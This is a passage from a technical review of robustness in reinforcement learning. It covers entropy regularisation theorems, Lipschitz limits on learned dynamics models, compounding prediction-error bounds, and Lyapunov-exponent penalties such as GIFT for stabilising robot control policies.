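A fixed uncertainty set treats all parameters alike. A further version uses the critic to compute how strongly the value responds to each parameter, and allows larger deviations in the parameters that affect it more. In the paper's example, a particle slides towards a target that is farther away horizontally than vertically. The normalised derivative of the value is 0.8 for horizontal friction and 0.6 for vertical friction, so the set allows horizontal friction to deviate more.

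The tests compared six methods on each task, changing one physical parameter at a time and averaging the reward over a range of values. The adaptive version had an average rank of 1.25 on both swinging up a pole and four-legged walking, while SAC without a penalty averaged 4.5 and 5.25. In the four-legged walking tests that varied friction, the adaptive version's average reward was 970, compared with 684 for SAC. On a standing task for a two-legged walker, their average ranks were 2.25 and 2.5, a negligible difference.

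Zhang, Wang and Boedecker also trained policies for the Unitree A1, another four-legged robot, in one fixed simulation and ran each policy 50 times on the real robot. The adaptive version stood up, but the policy without a penalty did not. In the walking task, the policy without a penalty hardly moved its legs. The adaptive version moved all four and gained some speed, but still did much worse than in simulation.

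### What entropy can and cannot replace

Entropy is a popular alternative penalty because it is easy to add to existing algorithms. Policy entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices over the actions, and state entropy measures how evenly it spreads its time over the states. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* that rewarding state entropy is exactly equivalent to planning for a certain set of worse rewards. They also prove that adding an entropy term is never exactly equivalent to planning for worse dynamics.

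Their Theorem 4.1 covers every term $\Omega(\pi,P)$ that depends only on the policy and the training dynamics. If $\Omega$ is not always zero, there is no uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}(P,\pi)$ for which

$$\inf_{P'\in\,\mathcal{U}(P,\pi)} J(\pi,P') = J(\pi,P) + \Omega(\pi,P)$$

holds for all rewards, where $J$ is the expected discounted reward. The proof uses an environment that gives the same reward everywhere. With a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, every policy earns 100 under any dynamics, so $\Omega$ would have to be zero. But rewarding policy entropy with a weight of 0.1 adds 6.9 points for a policy that chooses evenly between two actions, and no dynamics could produce a total of 106.9.

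The theorem rules out only exact equality across all reward functions with an uncertainty set chosen without reference to the reward, so entropy could still make a policy more robust. The theorem does not apply to the penalty of Derman and colleagues, because the values in that penalty depend on the reward. With constant rewards, however, their penalty is still positive, since the adversary can choose transition probabilities that sum to less than one. The gradient term of Kuang and colleagues is zero in that case, as it should be for real dynamics.

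Ashlag and colleagues do establish a weaker guarantee for state entropy. Let $d_P(s)$ be the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state $s$ under dynamics $P$. For positive rewards,

$$\inf_{P'} \mathbb{E}_{P'}[r] \;\ge\; \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log r] + \alpha\big(\mathcal{H}(d_P) - \log|\mathcal{S}|\big) - \epsilon\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, and the worst case runs over all dynamics $P'$ with

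$$\alpha\log\Big(\frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_s \Big(\frac{d_P(s)}{d_{P'}(s)}\Big)^{1/\alpha}\Big) \le \epsilon.$$

This condition limits how rarely the policy may reach a state that it often visited in training.

For example, suppose a policy splits its time equally between two states with rewards of 1 and 4, so it earns 2.5 per step on average. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the dynamics can reduce the share of time spent in the better state to about 35%, which lowers the average to 2.04. The theorem guarantees 1.81. Ashlag and colleagues do not claim that the bound is tight. In their analysis, adding policy entropy with the same weight only loosens it.

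Their experiments tested a change that small displacements do not cover. They trained agents to cross an empty grid or push a puck to a target, and then blocked part of the way with a wall. Agents trained with both entropies reached the goal more often than those trained with policy entropy alone, because they had learned several routes. When small obstacles were scattered evenly over the grid instead, policy entropy alone did slightly better. Both entropies can also harm an agent that has to avoid rare bad outcomes, because they can encourage it to try a risky action whose average reward is almost as high as a safe one's.

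State entropy is hard to estimate from a few runs. If it is estimated from a single run, an agent can score well by taking one long detour through many states, which teaches it no alternative routes. In the puck task, with only four runs per estimate, state entropy no longer had a clear advantage over policy entropy. The reward without the wall hardly changed, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem.

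## Smoothness constraints on a learned dynamics model

Many agents learn a model of the environment's dynamics from recorded transitions. This model is a neural network with weights and derivatives that can be computed exactly, so a smoothness penalty can be applied to it as to any other network. The penalty changes the agent's predictions but not the environment.

A smoother model could give more accurate predictions many steps ahead, derivatives that are more useful for choosing actions, and a policy that is more robust to disturbances during deployment. Papers tend not to distinguish these benefits, although the evidence for them differs greatly.

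### Building a limit into the model

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, rescales each weight matrix $W$ after every training update:

$$W \leftarrow \frac{W}{\max(1,\;\|W\|_2/c)}.$$

Here $\|W\|_2$ is the spectral norm and $c$ is the limit for that layer. With $c = 1.5$, the rule halves a matrix that stretches vectors by up to a factor of 3, and doesn't change a matrix that stretches them by at most a factor of 1.5. The rule is related to the spectral normalisation used in policy networks.

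Younger's model predicts the change in the state, so the next state is $z + g(z,a)$. Limiting the Lipschitz constant of $g$ to 0.2 limits that of the whole model to 1.2. It also means that the distance between two states under the same action can shrink by at most 20% in one step. Rigid ground stops a fast foot and a slow foot alike, so a model of this kind could not predict a landing in one step if its state consisted of foot speeds. Here, $z$ is a latent state, a list of numbers that an encoder network computes from the observation. The limit of 1.2 therefore applies to distances between these lists, which need not match distances in metres or radians.

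### How prediction errors compound

To predict several steps ahead, an agent feeds the model's output back in as the next input. Each step adds a new error and also stretches or shrinks the errors already there. Asadi and colleagues bound the result. Let $\Delta$ be the largest Wasserstein distance between the model's next-state distribution and the true one, over all states and actions. Let $K_F$ be the model's Lipschitz constant and $K_T$ the environment's, and let $\bar K$ be the smaller of the two. If the model and the environment start from the same state distribution and follow the same fixed sequence of actions, the distance $\delta(n)$ between their state distributions after $n$ steps satisfies

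$$\delta(n) \le \Delta\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\bar K^{\,i}.$$

The proof is by induction. After one step, the distance is at most $\Delta$ by definition. For step $n$, take the true distribution after $n-1$ steps and use the model for the last step only. This mixed prediction differs from the model's own prediction by at most $K_F\,\delta(n-1)$, because both apply the model to distributions that are $\delta(n-1)$ apart. It differs from the truth by at most $\Delta$, because only the last step differs. By the triangle inequality,

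$$\delta(n) \le K_F\,\delta(n-1) + \Delta,$$

and repeating this gives the sum with $K_F$. Using the environment for the last step of the model's prediction gives the same inequality with $K_T$. Both hold, so the smaller constant counts.

With a one-step error of 0.01, the bound gives these figures:

| Smaller constant $\bar K$ | 5 steps | 15 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
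| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 455 |

If the model's Lipschitz constant is below 1, earlier errors shrink at each step and the bound on the total prediction error levels off. For example, with a one-step error of at most 0.01 and a constant of 0.9, the bound levels off at 0.1. The bound grows exponentially with the number of steps if the constant is above 1, and the actual error can be as large as the bound. If a robot's lean $s$ grows by a factor of 1.2 per step and the model predicts $1.2s + 0.01$, the prediction is off by about 0.72 after 15 steps, which equals the bound.

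A second theorem carries the bound over to values. For a single fixed action and a reward with Lipschitz constant $K_R$, the model's value function differs from the true one by at most

$$\frac{\gamma K_R\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma\bar K)},$$

provided $\gamma\bar K < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $K_R = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.01$, this is about 9 for $\bar K = 0.9$ and 99 for $\bar K = 1$. For $\bar K = 1.2$ the theorem does not apply.

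### When the model is smoother than the world

Only the smaller constant enters the bound, so a smooth model can limit how fast errors grow in any environment. However, the bound also contains $\Delta$, which a model much smoother than the environment cannot keep small. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes this trade-off, and the leaning robot provides a numerical example. Without correction, leans of −0.5 and 0.5 become −0.6 and 0.6, which are 1.2 apart. A model with a constant of 0.9 can place its two predictions at most 0.9 apart, so at least one of them is wrong by 0.15 or more. Even if the error were no larger anywhere else, the 15-step bound would be 1.19, compared with 0.72 for the rougher model with an error of 0.01.

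A more worrying error is that the model $0.9s$ predicts a recovery when the real robot falls. Starting from a lean of 0.1, the real robot reaches 1.54 after 15 steps, but the model predicts 0.02. An agent trained in this model would have no incentive to correct the lean.

The conflict is worst at contacts, where the true function jumps. Suppose a foot that lands on a stair stays at height 0, and a foot that lands past the edge drops 20 centimetres. A model with a Lipschitz constant of 1.2 has to spread this drop over a ramp about 17 centimetres wide. If the ramp is centred on the edge, the model's predictions are wrong for all landings within 8 centimetres of the edge. For a foot that lands 2 centimetres past it, the model predicts a drop of 12 centimetres instead of 20. With a constant of 20, the ramp is only a centimetre wide, and the average error over a metre of landing positions falls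 from 8.3 millimetres to 0.5.

The largest error does not fall, because any continuous function must be wrong by at least half the jump somewhere near the edge. Half the jump is 10 centimetres here, so $\Delta$, the largest error over all states, is at least 0.1 for every model with a finite Lipschitz constant. The 15-step bound is then at least 0.79, even with $\bar K = 0.9$. The theorem still holds for an environment with jumps, but it no longer guarantees an accurate prediction.

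The average error is often more relevant than the largest one, and where it must be small depends on which constant the proof uses. With the model's constant, one-step predictions need to be accurate only in the states that the real robot reaches, so their accuracy can be checked against recorded data. With the environment's constant, they need to be accurate in the states that the model predicts, which the robot may never visit.

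### An intermediate limit works best

Asadi and colleagues tested the trade-off on two small tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a pendulum. For the cart, they trained models on 15,000 recorded transitions and kept the network's weights below a limit. For each limit they tried, they trained 20 models and selected the one with the median validation error. They then trained a policy in this model and tested it on the actual task. They did the same for the pendulum with 10,000 transitions. On both tasks, an intermediate limit gave the highest reward.

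This fits the theory, since a tight limit raises the one-step error and a loose one lets errors compound. But the reported measure is the reward, and a limit on the weights could also produce the same pattern by preventing overfitting to a small data set. In a separate test, five networks learned five functions from 30 points, and the error was again lowest at an intermediate limit, even though the test involved no multi-step prediction.

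Smoothness also matters less if nearby states do not have similar values. In 100,000 randomly generated problems with ten states each, the Wasserstein error of a model predicted its value error well when neighbouring states had similar rewards. When the rewards were random, it did so no better than total variation or KL divergence.

### The policy inside the prediction

The compounding bound assumes a fixed list of actions, but a policy chooses each action based on the current state. In the model that state is a prediction, so a prediction error also changes the next action. This can keep the accumulated error small. With the correction of $0.7s$, the leaning robot's closed loop halves the existing error at each step, so one-step errors of 0.01 never add up to more than 0.02, compared with the 0.72 that the bound allows for fixed actions. A policy that overcorrects can push the error above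 0.72.

Fan and Ramadge (2020), in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, include the policy from the start. They describe its behaviour by the discounted share of time it spends in each state. A correct description satisfies a consistency rule: if one moves all the probability forward by one step, discounts it by $\gamma$ and adds the starting distribution with weight $1-\gamma$, the same description comes back. Under a deterministic policy, one such update brings two different descriptions closer in Wasserstein distance if $\gamma\eta < 1$, where

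$$\eta = L_s + L_a L_\pi.$$

Here $L_s$ and $L_a$ are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics with respect to the state and the action, and $L_\pi$ is the policy's Lipschitz constant. For a stochastic policy, $\eta$ also includes a term for how quickly the policy's randomness changes with the state.

This condition makes the error easy to bound. Take the description that is correct for the real environment and update it once with the model's dynamics. If the model's average one-step error on the recorded data is $\epsilon$, the update moves the description by at most $\gamma\epsilon$. Each further update moves it by at most $\gamma\eta$ times as much as the one before, so the model's own description is at most $\gamma\epsilon/(1-\gamma\eta)$ away. If the reward depends only on the state and has constant $L_r$, the total discounted reward in the model is wrong by at most

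$$\frac{L_r\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma\eta)}.$$

The average error replaces the largest error $\Delta$, which is an improvement at contacts. The condition on $\eta$ is still hard to meet because, like the earlier bounds on the closed loop, it does not account for cancellation between the policy and the environment.

Fan and Ramadge argue that ordinary control tasks meet the condition if the time step is short enough, since the state then hardly changes in one step and $\eta$ is close to 1. In their example, the state is the position and velocity of a mass, and the policy chooses its acceleration. With a policy constant of 1 and a time step of 0.01 seconds, $\eta$ is about 1.015, which is too large for $\gamma = 0.99$. A step of 0.001 seconds lowers $\eta$ to 1.0015 and satisfies the condition, but it also shortens the horizon for $\gamma = 0.99$ from one second to a tenth of a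 second. Restoring the one-second horizon requires $\gamma = 0.999$, and the condition then fails again.

Their more practical remedy is to keep the predictions short. A branched rollout starts from a state that the real robot visited and runs in the model for a few steps, which amounts to using a smaller discount factor $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.9$, or about ten steps, the condition allows $\eta$ up to 1.11. But shortening the rollouts adds a term to the bound that remains even if the model is perfect. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this term is 10 points out of a possible 100 for $\beta = 0.9$. Luo, Xu and colleagues note that some methods run the model for fewer than ten steps because the usual error bounds grow with the square of the horizon.

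If the condition fails and the model's Lipschitz constant in the state is only slightly above 1, Fan and Ramadge can prove only that a policy that does well in the real environment also does well in the model. Training requires the reverse guarantee, because the agent finds its policy in the model and then uses it in the real environment.

### A smoother critic with an ordinary model

A prediction error does harm only if it changes the agent's value estimate, and a smooth critic limits that change. In *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) therefore smooth the critic rather than the model.

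Zheng and colleagues started from the unexplained observation that model-based agents usually learn better from an ensemble, a set of networks that each predict a distribution over next states, than from a single network. On the simulated Humanoid, an ensemble of seven had about the same squared prediction error as a single deterministic model, but the critic trained on the ensemble's predictions had a much smaller Lipschitz constant, and model errors distorted its values much less. They suspected that the variation among the ensemble's predictions smooths the critic, in which case a direct penalty could replace the ensemble.

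The penalty searches for a state near each recorded one where the critic's value differs most, and reduces that difference. On five simulated robots, with eight training runs each, a single model with this penalty matched or beat the ensemble. On Humanoid, it reached the ensemble's final reward in about 60% of the environment steps the ensemble needed. Training on Walker took 45 hours, compared with 60 for the ensemble and 30 for a single model without the penalty.

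A global limit on the critic worked less well. On Walker, a limit tight enough to match the penalty's effect on model errors made the agent clearly worse. In a smaller pendulum experiment, limits between 1,000 and 4,000 worked best, since a tighter limit kept the critic from fitting its targets.

The results show that a smooth critic can replace an ensemble on these tasks, but the proposed explanation is less certain. When random noise replaced the search on Walker, the agent did only slightly better than with no noise, even though an ensemble's variation is also random. Other researchers have found that limiting the critic stabilises training even without a model, so part of the gain may be unrelated to prediction errors.

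### Smoother world models and faster learning

In *Dreaming Smoothly and Sample Efficiently with Gradient Penalized Latent Dynamics*, Sonigra and Kumar (2026) apply a smoothness penalty to DreamerV3, an agent that learns a latent model and trains its policy on imagined trajectories. At each step, DreamerV3 predicts a distribution over the latent state from memory and forms a corrected distribution that also uses the new observation. The penalty makes the corrected distribution less sensitive to its inputs. It affects the predicted distribution only indirectly, because training pulls the two together.

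The penalty is the sum of all squared derivatives, which would normally take one backward pass per output to compute. Sonigra and Kumar estimate it by giving each output a random sign, adding the outputs and differentiating the total. If two outputs have derivatives 3 and 4 with respect to one input, the total has a derivative of size 7 or 1 with equal probability. The squares, 49 and 1, average 25, the correct sum of $3^2$ and $4^2$. The penalty starts strong and weakens as data accumulate, falling to half its initial strength after 3,000 updates. A constant strong penalty worked less well.

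After a million steps on 18 simulated tasks with joint and body measurements as observations, the reward was on average 17.7% higher than with plain DreamerV3. Much of this gain comes from hopper-hop, where the reward rose from 82 to 197, with large differences between training runs. Without that task, the average gain is about 10%. The gains were smaller when the agent learned from camera images.

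Sonigra and Kumar warn that the penalty may work less well in environments with important discontinuities, yet a hopping robot, which strikes the ground at every hop, gained the most. This may be because the penalty decays, which lets the model become steeper once it has enough data. Sonigra and Kumar also confirmed that the latent distributions became less sensitive to small changes in their inputs. The main result is faster learning, which could come from better long-range predictions, but reward does not measure how far ahead the predictions were accurate.

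### Gradients for planning

The evidence on usable gradients comes from Younger's planner. It starts from a sequence of ten actions, replaces the model with a linear approximation around that plan, solves the simpler problem, and repeats. The method works well only if the approximation stays accurate over the distance each iteration moves the plan.

A small Lipschitz constant does not ensure this, because it limits the slope but not how fast the slope changes. The slope of $\sqrt{t^2 + 0.05^2}$ stays between −1 and 1, but it changes sharply around $t = 0$. The tangent at the function's lowest point gives 0.05 at $t = 0.1$, while the true value is 0.11. Younger therefore rounds off the corners in the network's activation functions and proves a bound on the approximation error that depends on both the layer limits and the amount of rounding.

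The test used two navigation tasks in which a simulated robot drives to a goal among hazards. For each task, Younger used recorded data to train one model with a limit of 1.2, one with a limit of 1.5 and one with no limit. On the first task, the planner ran out of its 40 iterations in 33% to 44% of steps without a limit and in 2% to 29% with a limit of 1.5. Over both tasks and five safety margins, the models with a limit did better than the model without one in 18 of 20 comparisons, with no loss of reward. Younger trained only one model per setting, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the improvement.

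Better convergence did not make the robot clearly safer. Across all six models, the planner broke the safety rules about as often as gradient-free planners that try many random action sequences. The safety constraint applies to the model's predictions, so the robot can still hit a real obstacle when it follows a plan that is optimal in the model.

### Robustness in the real environment

A smoother model can make the final policy less robust. Suppose the leaning robot's model predicts $gs + a$, and training chooses the correction $k$ that minimises $(g-k)^2 + 3.5k^2$, where the second term penalises effort. This gives $k = g/4.5$. With an accurate model, $g = 1.2$ and $k = 0.27$, and the real robot recovers slowly from a shove. With an over-smooth model, $g = 0.9$ and $k = 0.2$, and the lean never shrinks. With a model that is too rough, $g = 1.5$ and $k = 0.33$, which prepares the robot better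 for extra weight. If a load raises the real growth factor to 1.3, the robot still recovers under this policy but falls under the policy from the accurate model.

None of the experiments above tests whether a smoother model makes a policy more robust. Asadi, Zheng, Sonigra and their colleagues measured rewards in the environments that supplied the training data, and did not report results with altered masses, friction or sensors. *Deep SPI* (2025) proves that a new policy will improve on the old one, assuming a latent model with finite Lipschitz constants for each policy, but these guarantees also apply only to the original environment and do not account for a later change in its dynamics.

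Methods that aim for safe behaviour despite model errors add a separate safeguard. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) trains a latent model for gradient-based planning, but the planner also uses calibrated uncertainty sets, which describe how far the model's predictions may be wrong. It looks for plans that remain safe within those sets. A model can also be used to estimate how fast nearby trajectories separate under a policy, but it must then reproduce the environment's roughness.

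## Training the policy to stop small differences from growing

When someone nudges a walking robot, the policy and the environment together determine whether the effect of the nudge fades or grows. Smoothing the policy, the critic or a learned model influences this only indirectly. Several methods instead measure how small differences change over time in the closed loop, and train the policy to keep them from growing.

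### The maximal Lyapunov exponent

Suppose two copies of a robot start a tiny distance $d_0$ apart and follow the same policy, and let $d_t$ be the distance between them after $t$ steps. The maximal Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average exponential rate at which they separate, in the starting direction where the distance grows fastest:

$$\lambda = \lim_{t\to\infty}\;\lim_{d_0\to 0}\;\frac{1}{t}\,\ln\frac{d_t}{d_0}.$$

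So $d_t$ is roughly $d_0e^{\lambda t}$ while the copies are still close. Nearly identical trajectories diverge if $\lambda$ is positive and converge if it is negative. For the leaning robot, $\lambda$ is the logarithm of the closed-loop factor, so it is 0.18 when the factor is 1.2 and −0.69 when the factor is 0.5.

The limit of zero starting distance has to be taken before the limit of infinite time. A robot's joints can only bend to a certain angle, so two copies that start a fixed distance apart can't keep separating forever. The average growth rate of the distance between them would eventually fall to zero, even if they had separated quickly at first.

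The exponent is an average, whereas a Lipschitz constant is a maximum. Suppose a stride takes two time steps, and differences are multiplied by 3 in the first and by 1/4 in the second. The closed loop then has a Lipschitz constant of at least 3, but the whole stride multiplies differences by 3/4, so the exponent is −0.14 per time step. The exponent also accounts for cancellation between the policy's reaction and the environment's, which the product of their Lipschitz constants does not.

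A system with $N$ state variables has $N$ exponents, and their sum shows whether a small cloud of states grows or shrinks in volume. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a closed loop unstable if both the largest exponent and the sum are positive, and chaotic if the largest is positive but the sum is negative. In a chaotic loop, nearby trajectories separate but stay within a bounded region, so a robot may keep walking well even though nobody can predict where its feet will be a minute later. A positive exponent alone does not prove chaos, because a system at an unstable balance point can also have one (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023, *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*).

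### Estimating the exponent from pairs of runs

The estimate requires a simulator that can start from a chosen state, but no derivatives. The 2024 paper uses a standard procedure, which works as follows for the largest exponent:

1. Start one run from a state $s$ and another from a state $10^{-4}$ away.
2. After 10 steps, record the logarithm of the factor by which the distance has changed.
3. Move the second run back to a distance of $10^{-4}$ from the first, in the same direction as before, and continue.
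4. After 1,000 steps, add up the logarithms and divide by 1,000.

If the distance grows from 0.0001 to 0.000495 in 10 steps, the logarithm of the growth factor is 1.6 and the estimated exponent is 0.16 per step. Without the third step, the copies would be 1 unit apart after about 58 steps, and the rest of the run would be of little use for measuring how small differences grow. Finding all the exponents takes one extra copy per state variable. The paper averages the results over 20 starting states.

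It applies this procedure to seven simulated tasks and three algorithms (SAC, Dreamer V3, and TD3, a successor to DDPG). With an agent that took no actions, the exponent was zero on every task. SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on the three simplest tasks (moving a point mass, balancing a pole, and swinging a pole up). For the two-legged Walker and the running Cheetah, all three algorithms had positive exponents. The sensitivity of these robots therefore comes from the policy's interaction with the environment.

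However, an exponent of zero without actions doesn't show that the environment is smooth. A Walker without motor commands probably collapses and lies still, so a one-millimetre difference in its starting position stays one millimetre.

The rewards were sensitive on the Walker and Cheetah tasks too. In one example, changing the initial torso angle of a SAC-controlled Walker by at most 0.0005 degrees made the runs visibly separate after about 50 steps, and their total rewards differed considerably. On the simple tasks, the reward had a negative exponent even under Dreamer V3, whose states diverged slightly.

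### A threshold for smooth values

Bounding the exponent is a less demanding condition for a smooth value function than limiting how far the closed loop can stretch distances in one step. Suppose two runs that start $d$ apart are never more than $Kde^{\lambda t}$ apart after $t$ steps, for some constant $K$. The discounted differences in reward, added up as for the one-step limit, then have a finite total if $\lambda < -\ln\gamma$. Wang and colleagues use this argument to show that the value function is Lipschitz at the starting state under this condition. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the threshold is about 0.01, so differences may grow by about 1% per step on average.

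Above the threshold, differences grow faster than discounting reduces their effect. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let 1 be the largest possible distance between two states. Two runs that start $d$ apart reach that distance after about $T = \ln(1/d)/\lambda$ steps. Their rewards may be completely different from then on, which changes the value by up to $\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)$. Substituting for $T$ gives

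$$\gamma^T = d^{\,\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{-\ln\gamma}{\lambda}.$$

The value is then only guaranteed to be Hölder continuous, meaning that the values of two starting states a distance $d$ apart differ by at most a constant times $d^{\,\alpha}$. This is weaker than Lipschitz continuity because $\alpha$ is below 1. For the Walker that Dreamer V3 trained to walk, the Lyapunov exponent is 0.1614 and $\alpha$ is about 0.06. Halving the bound on the difference in value would require the two starting states to be about 68,000 times closer together.

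The 2024 paper overstates the theorem by claiming that returns are Lipschitz only if the exponent is below the threshold. Wang and colleagues point out that a constant reward gives a smooth result however chaotic the dynamics are. They do prove that no better guarantee is possible in general, using a system much like the uncorrected leaning robot.

The second theorem makes the same claim about the total reward as a function of the policy's weights. A small change to a weight slightly changes the robot's trajectory, and this difference can then grow. Above the threshold, the graph of the reward against the weights can be fractal, so there may be no slope for gradient-based training to follow. Over a finite run with differentiable dynamics, the slope always exists but can be too steep to be useful.

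To test for this roughness, Wang and colleagues randomly change a policy's weights by a typical size $\sigma$ and measure the variance of the total reward. If the reward is smooth, the variance is proportional to $\sigma^2$, which gives a slope of 2 on a log-log plot. For an inverted pendulum, the slope was 1.98. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, the estimated Hölder exponent was only 0.43, even with a discount factor of 0.9. For Hopper, the reward along one direction in weight space was almost a straight line with a discount factor of 0.8 but very jagged with 0.99. All these policies had random weights, so the results help explain why training can fail but do not show how trained robots behave.

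A smoothness penalty on the critic doesn't remove this roughness. If a policy's true value function is not Lipschitz, a smooth critic can only approximate it, and the robot remains as sensitive as before unless the policy also changes.

### A penalty on diverging predictions

*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* tries to lower the exponent by adding a penalty to Dreamer V3. The agent's learned dynamics model can start several times from the same situation, which a physical robot cannot. The penalty takes four steps:

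1. Encode the current observation as a probability distribution over latent states, and draw three latent states from it.
2. For each of the three, sample an action from the policy. The model then updates its memory, draws the next latent state and predicts the robot's next state.
3. Compute the variance of the three predicted states and the variance of the three memories, and add the two together.
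4. Repeat the second and third steps over the 15 steps that Dreamer V3 looks ahead. Add the total variance to the policy's loss.

For example, predicted leans of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 have a variance of about 0.00027. The next variance is 44% larger if the policy lets the leans grow by a factor of 1.2, and three quarters smaller if it halves them. The penalty therefore favours corrections that bring the three predicted leans closer together.

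This penalty includes the effect of actions on future states, which a penalty on the policy alone does not, and the model can supply the derivatives. The rest of the policy loss still rewards high returns and varied actions. The paper used three futures to keep training time close to that of the original agent, though more would give a more accurate estimate of the variance.

The table shows average results over three training runs per task.

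| Task | Exponent, no penalty | Exponent, penalty | Reward, no penalty | Reward, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 870 | 881 |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 979 | 971 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781 | 866 |
| Walker Stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973 | 962 |
| Walker Walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 949 | 951 |
| Walker Run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646 | 698 |
| Cheetah Run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 738 | 675 |

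The exponent fell on six of the seven tasks and rose on Cartpole Swingup. It became negative only on Pointmass. It fell by 61% on Walker Stand but by only 7% to 18% on the other four tasks where it fell. On Walker Walk, a difference of 0.0001 would take 66 steps to grow to 1 instead of 57. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, only Pointmass ended below the threshold for a guaranteed Lipschitz value. Rewards changed little on most tasks, although they fell by 8% on Cheetah Run and rose by 11% on Cartpole Swingup.

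The paper also tested the policies, which had trained without noise, by adding Gaussian noise to the observations with a standard deviation of up to 1. The penalty improved the reward under noise on four of six tasks and made little difference on the other two, Walker Stand and Cheetah Run.

These gains don't match the changes in the exponents. Walker Stand's exponent fell the most among the six tasks, but its reward under noise showed no clear gain. Cartpole Swingup did better under noise despite a rise in its exponent. Sensor noise also differs from the single displacement that the exponent describes. A correction of 1.2 removes the leaning robot's lean in one step, which gives an exponent of minus infinity. With a noisy sensor, however, the variance of the lean is more than three times as large as with the weaker correction of 0.37.

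### Sensitivity and the model's own randomness

The paper treats the variance between the three futures as an estimate of how fast nearby states separate. But the futures also differ because the model and the policy make new random choices at every step. With a closed-loop factor of $c$ and new randomness of variance $q$ at each step, the leaning robot's variance $v$ follows

$$v_{t+1} = c^2 v_t + q.$$

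Suppose all three copies start from the same lean. A loop that increases every difference by 20% per step, with $q = 0.0001$, has a variance of about 0.054 after 15 steps. A loop that halves every difference at each step, but with $q = 0.04$, has a variance of about 0.053. The penalty at that step is nearly the same, although the first robot is falling over and the second is stable but hard to predict.

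For a fixed amount of randomness, a smaller $c$ always lowers the variance, so the penalty encourages stability. But the policy can also lower the variance by acting less randomly or by staying in states where the model has low uncertainty. If the policy, the encoder and the model were all deterministic, the three futures would be identical and the penalty would be zero even in a chaotic system.

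Dreamer V3 describes each latent state with 32 variables, each of which takes one of 32 categories, so two random draws can differ by whole categories rather than by infinitesimal amounts. The paper's conclusion more accurately describes the agent as optimising its confidence in future trajectories along with its expected reward. The penalty may also explain the results under noise, because noisy observations change the latent states and the penalty has already trained the policy to behave similarly when those states vary.

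A more direct test would start the copies from slightly different states and use the same random numbers in all of them, so that only the initial difference could make their futures diverge. The estimate would still depend on the model's accuracy, and the paper warns that the penalty may be less effective where the model captures the dynamics poorly.

The short horizon also makes small exponents hard to detect. With Cartpole Swingup's original exponent of 0.0149, a difference grows by only 25% in 15 steps, which the random choices could easily hide. On Walker Walk, it grows about elevenfold in the same number of steps.

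### GIFT: rewarding a return to the best run

Young and Pugeault, who proposed this penalty, later developed a method that needs no learned model. Their paper *GIFT* (2026) attributes part of the instability to reward functions that leave much of the robot's state unconstrained. For example, the reward in the Humanoid Walk task depends only on the height, angle and speed of the torso, so the policy has no incentive to correct an unusual arm position, even if the difference later spreads to the rest of the body.

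GIFT first trains a policy for the task in the usual way. It then runs this policy from 128 starting states, for 1,000 steps each, and keeps the trajectory with the highest total reward as a reference. Finally, it continues training the policy, replacing the task reward with a reward for following the reference.

To compute the new reward, the software finds the reference observation closest to the robot's current observation $o_t$. The target $\tau(o_t)$ is the observation that came one step later in the reference. The robot then earns

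$$\hat r_t = \frac{1}{1+\kappa^2\,\|o_{t+1}-\tau(o_t)\|^2},$$

where $\kappa^2 = 17/3$. An exact match earns 1 point, a distance of 0.42 earns about half a point, and a distance of 1 earns 0.15. Every observed variable counts, so the robot has a reason to correct its arms as well as its torso. Because the target is always one step ahead, the robot also can't earn the full reward by stopping at a convenient point along the reference.

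This works with a black-box environment, because the reward is computed from observations alone and an ordinary learning algorithm can maximise it. Young and Pugeault use derivatives of the closed loop only after training, to measure the exponent. The table gives the exponents for SAC and PPO, averaged over three training runs and 100 starting states.

| Task | SAC | SAC with GIFT | PPO | PPO with GIFT |
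|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Stand | 0.0433 | 0.0036 | 0.0084 | 0.0065 |
| Walker Walk | 0.0661 | 0.0047 | 0.0455 | 0.0526 |
| Walker Run | 0.0841 | 0.0106 | 0.1068 | 0.0635 |
| Humanoid Stand | 0.0654 | 0.0057 | 0.0116 | 0.0036 |
| Humanoid Walk | 0.1918 | 0.0034 | 0.0117 | 0.0048 |
| Humanoid Run | 0.2058 | 0.0040 | 0.0096 | 0.0064 |

GIFT reduced the exponent of the SAC policies by a factor of 8 to 56. On Humanoid Walk, a difference of 0.0001 would grow to 1 in about 48 steps before GIFT and about 2,700 steps after it, if growth stayed exponential. The exponent ended below the threshold of 0.01 for five of the six SAC policies and just above it for Walker Run.

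None of the exponents became negative, but the exponent for a walking robot can hardly fall below zero. If two copies of the robot follow the same path, one slightly ahead of the other, the delay between them normally neither grows nor shrinks, even if the policy corrects every departure from the path.

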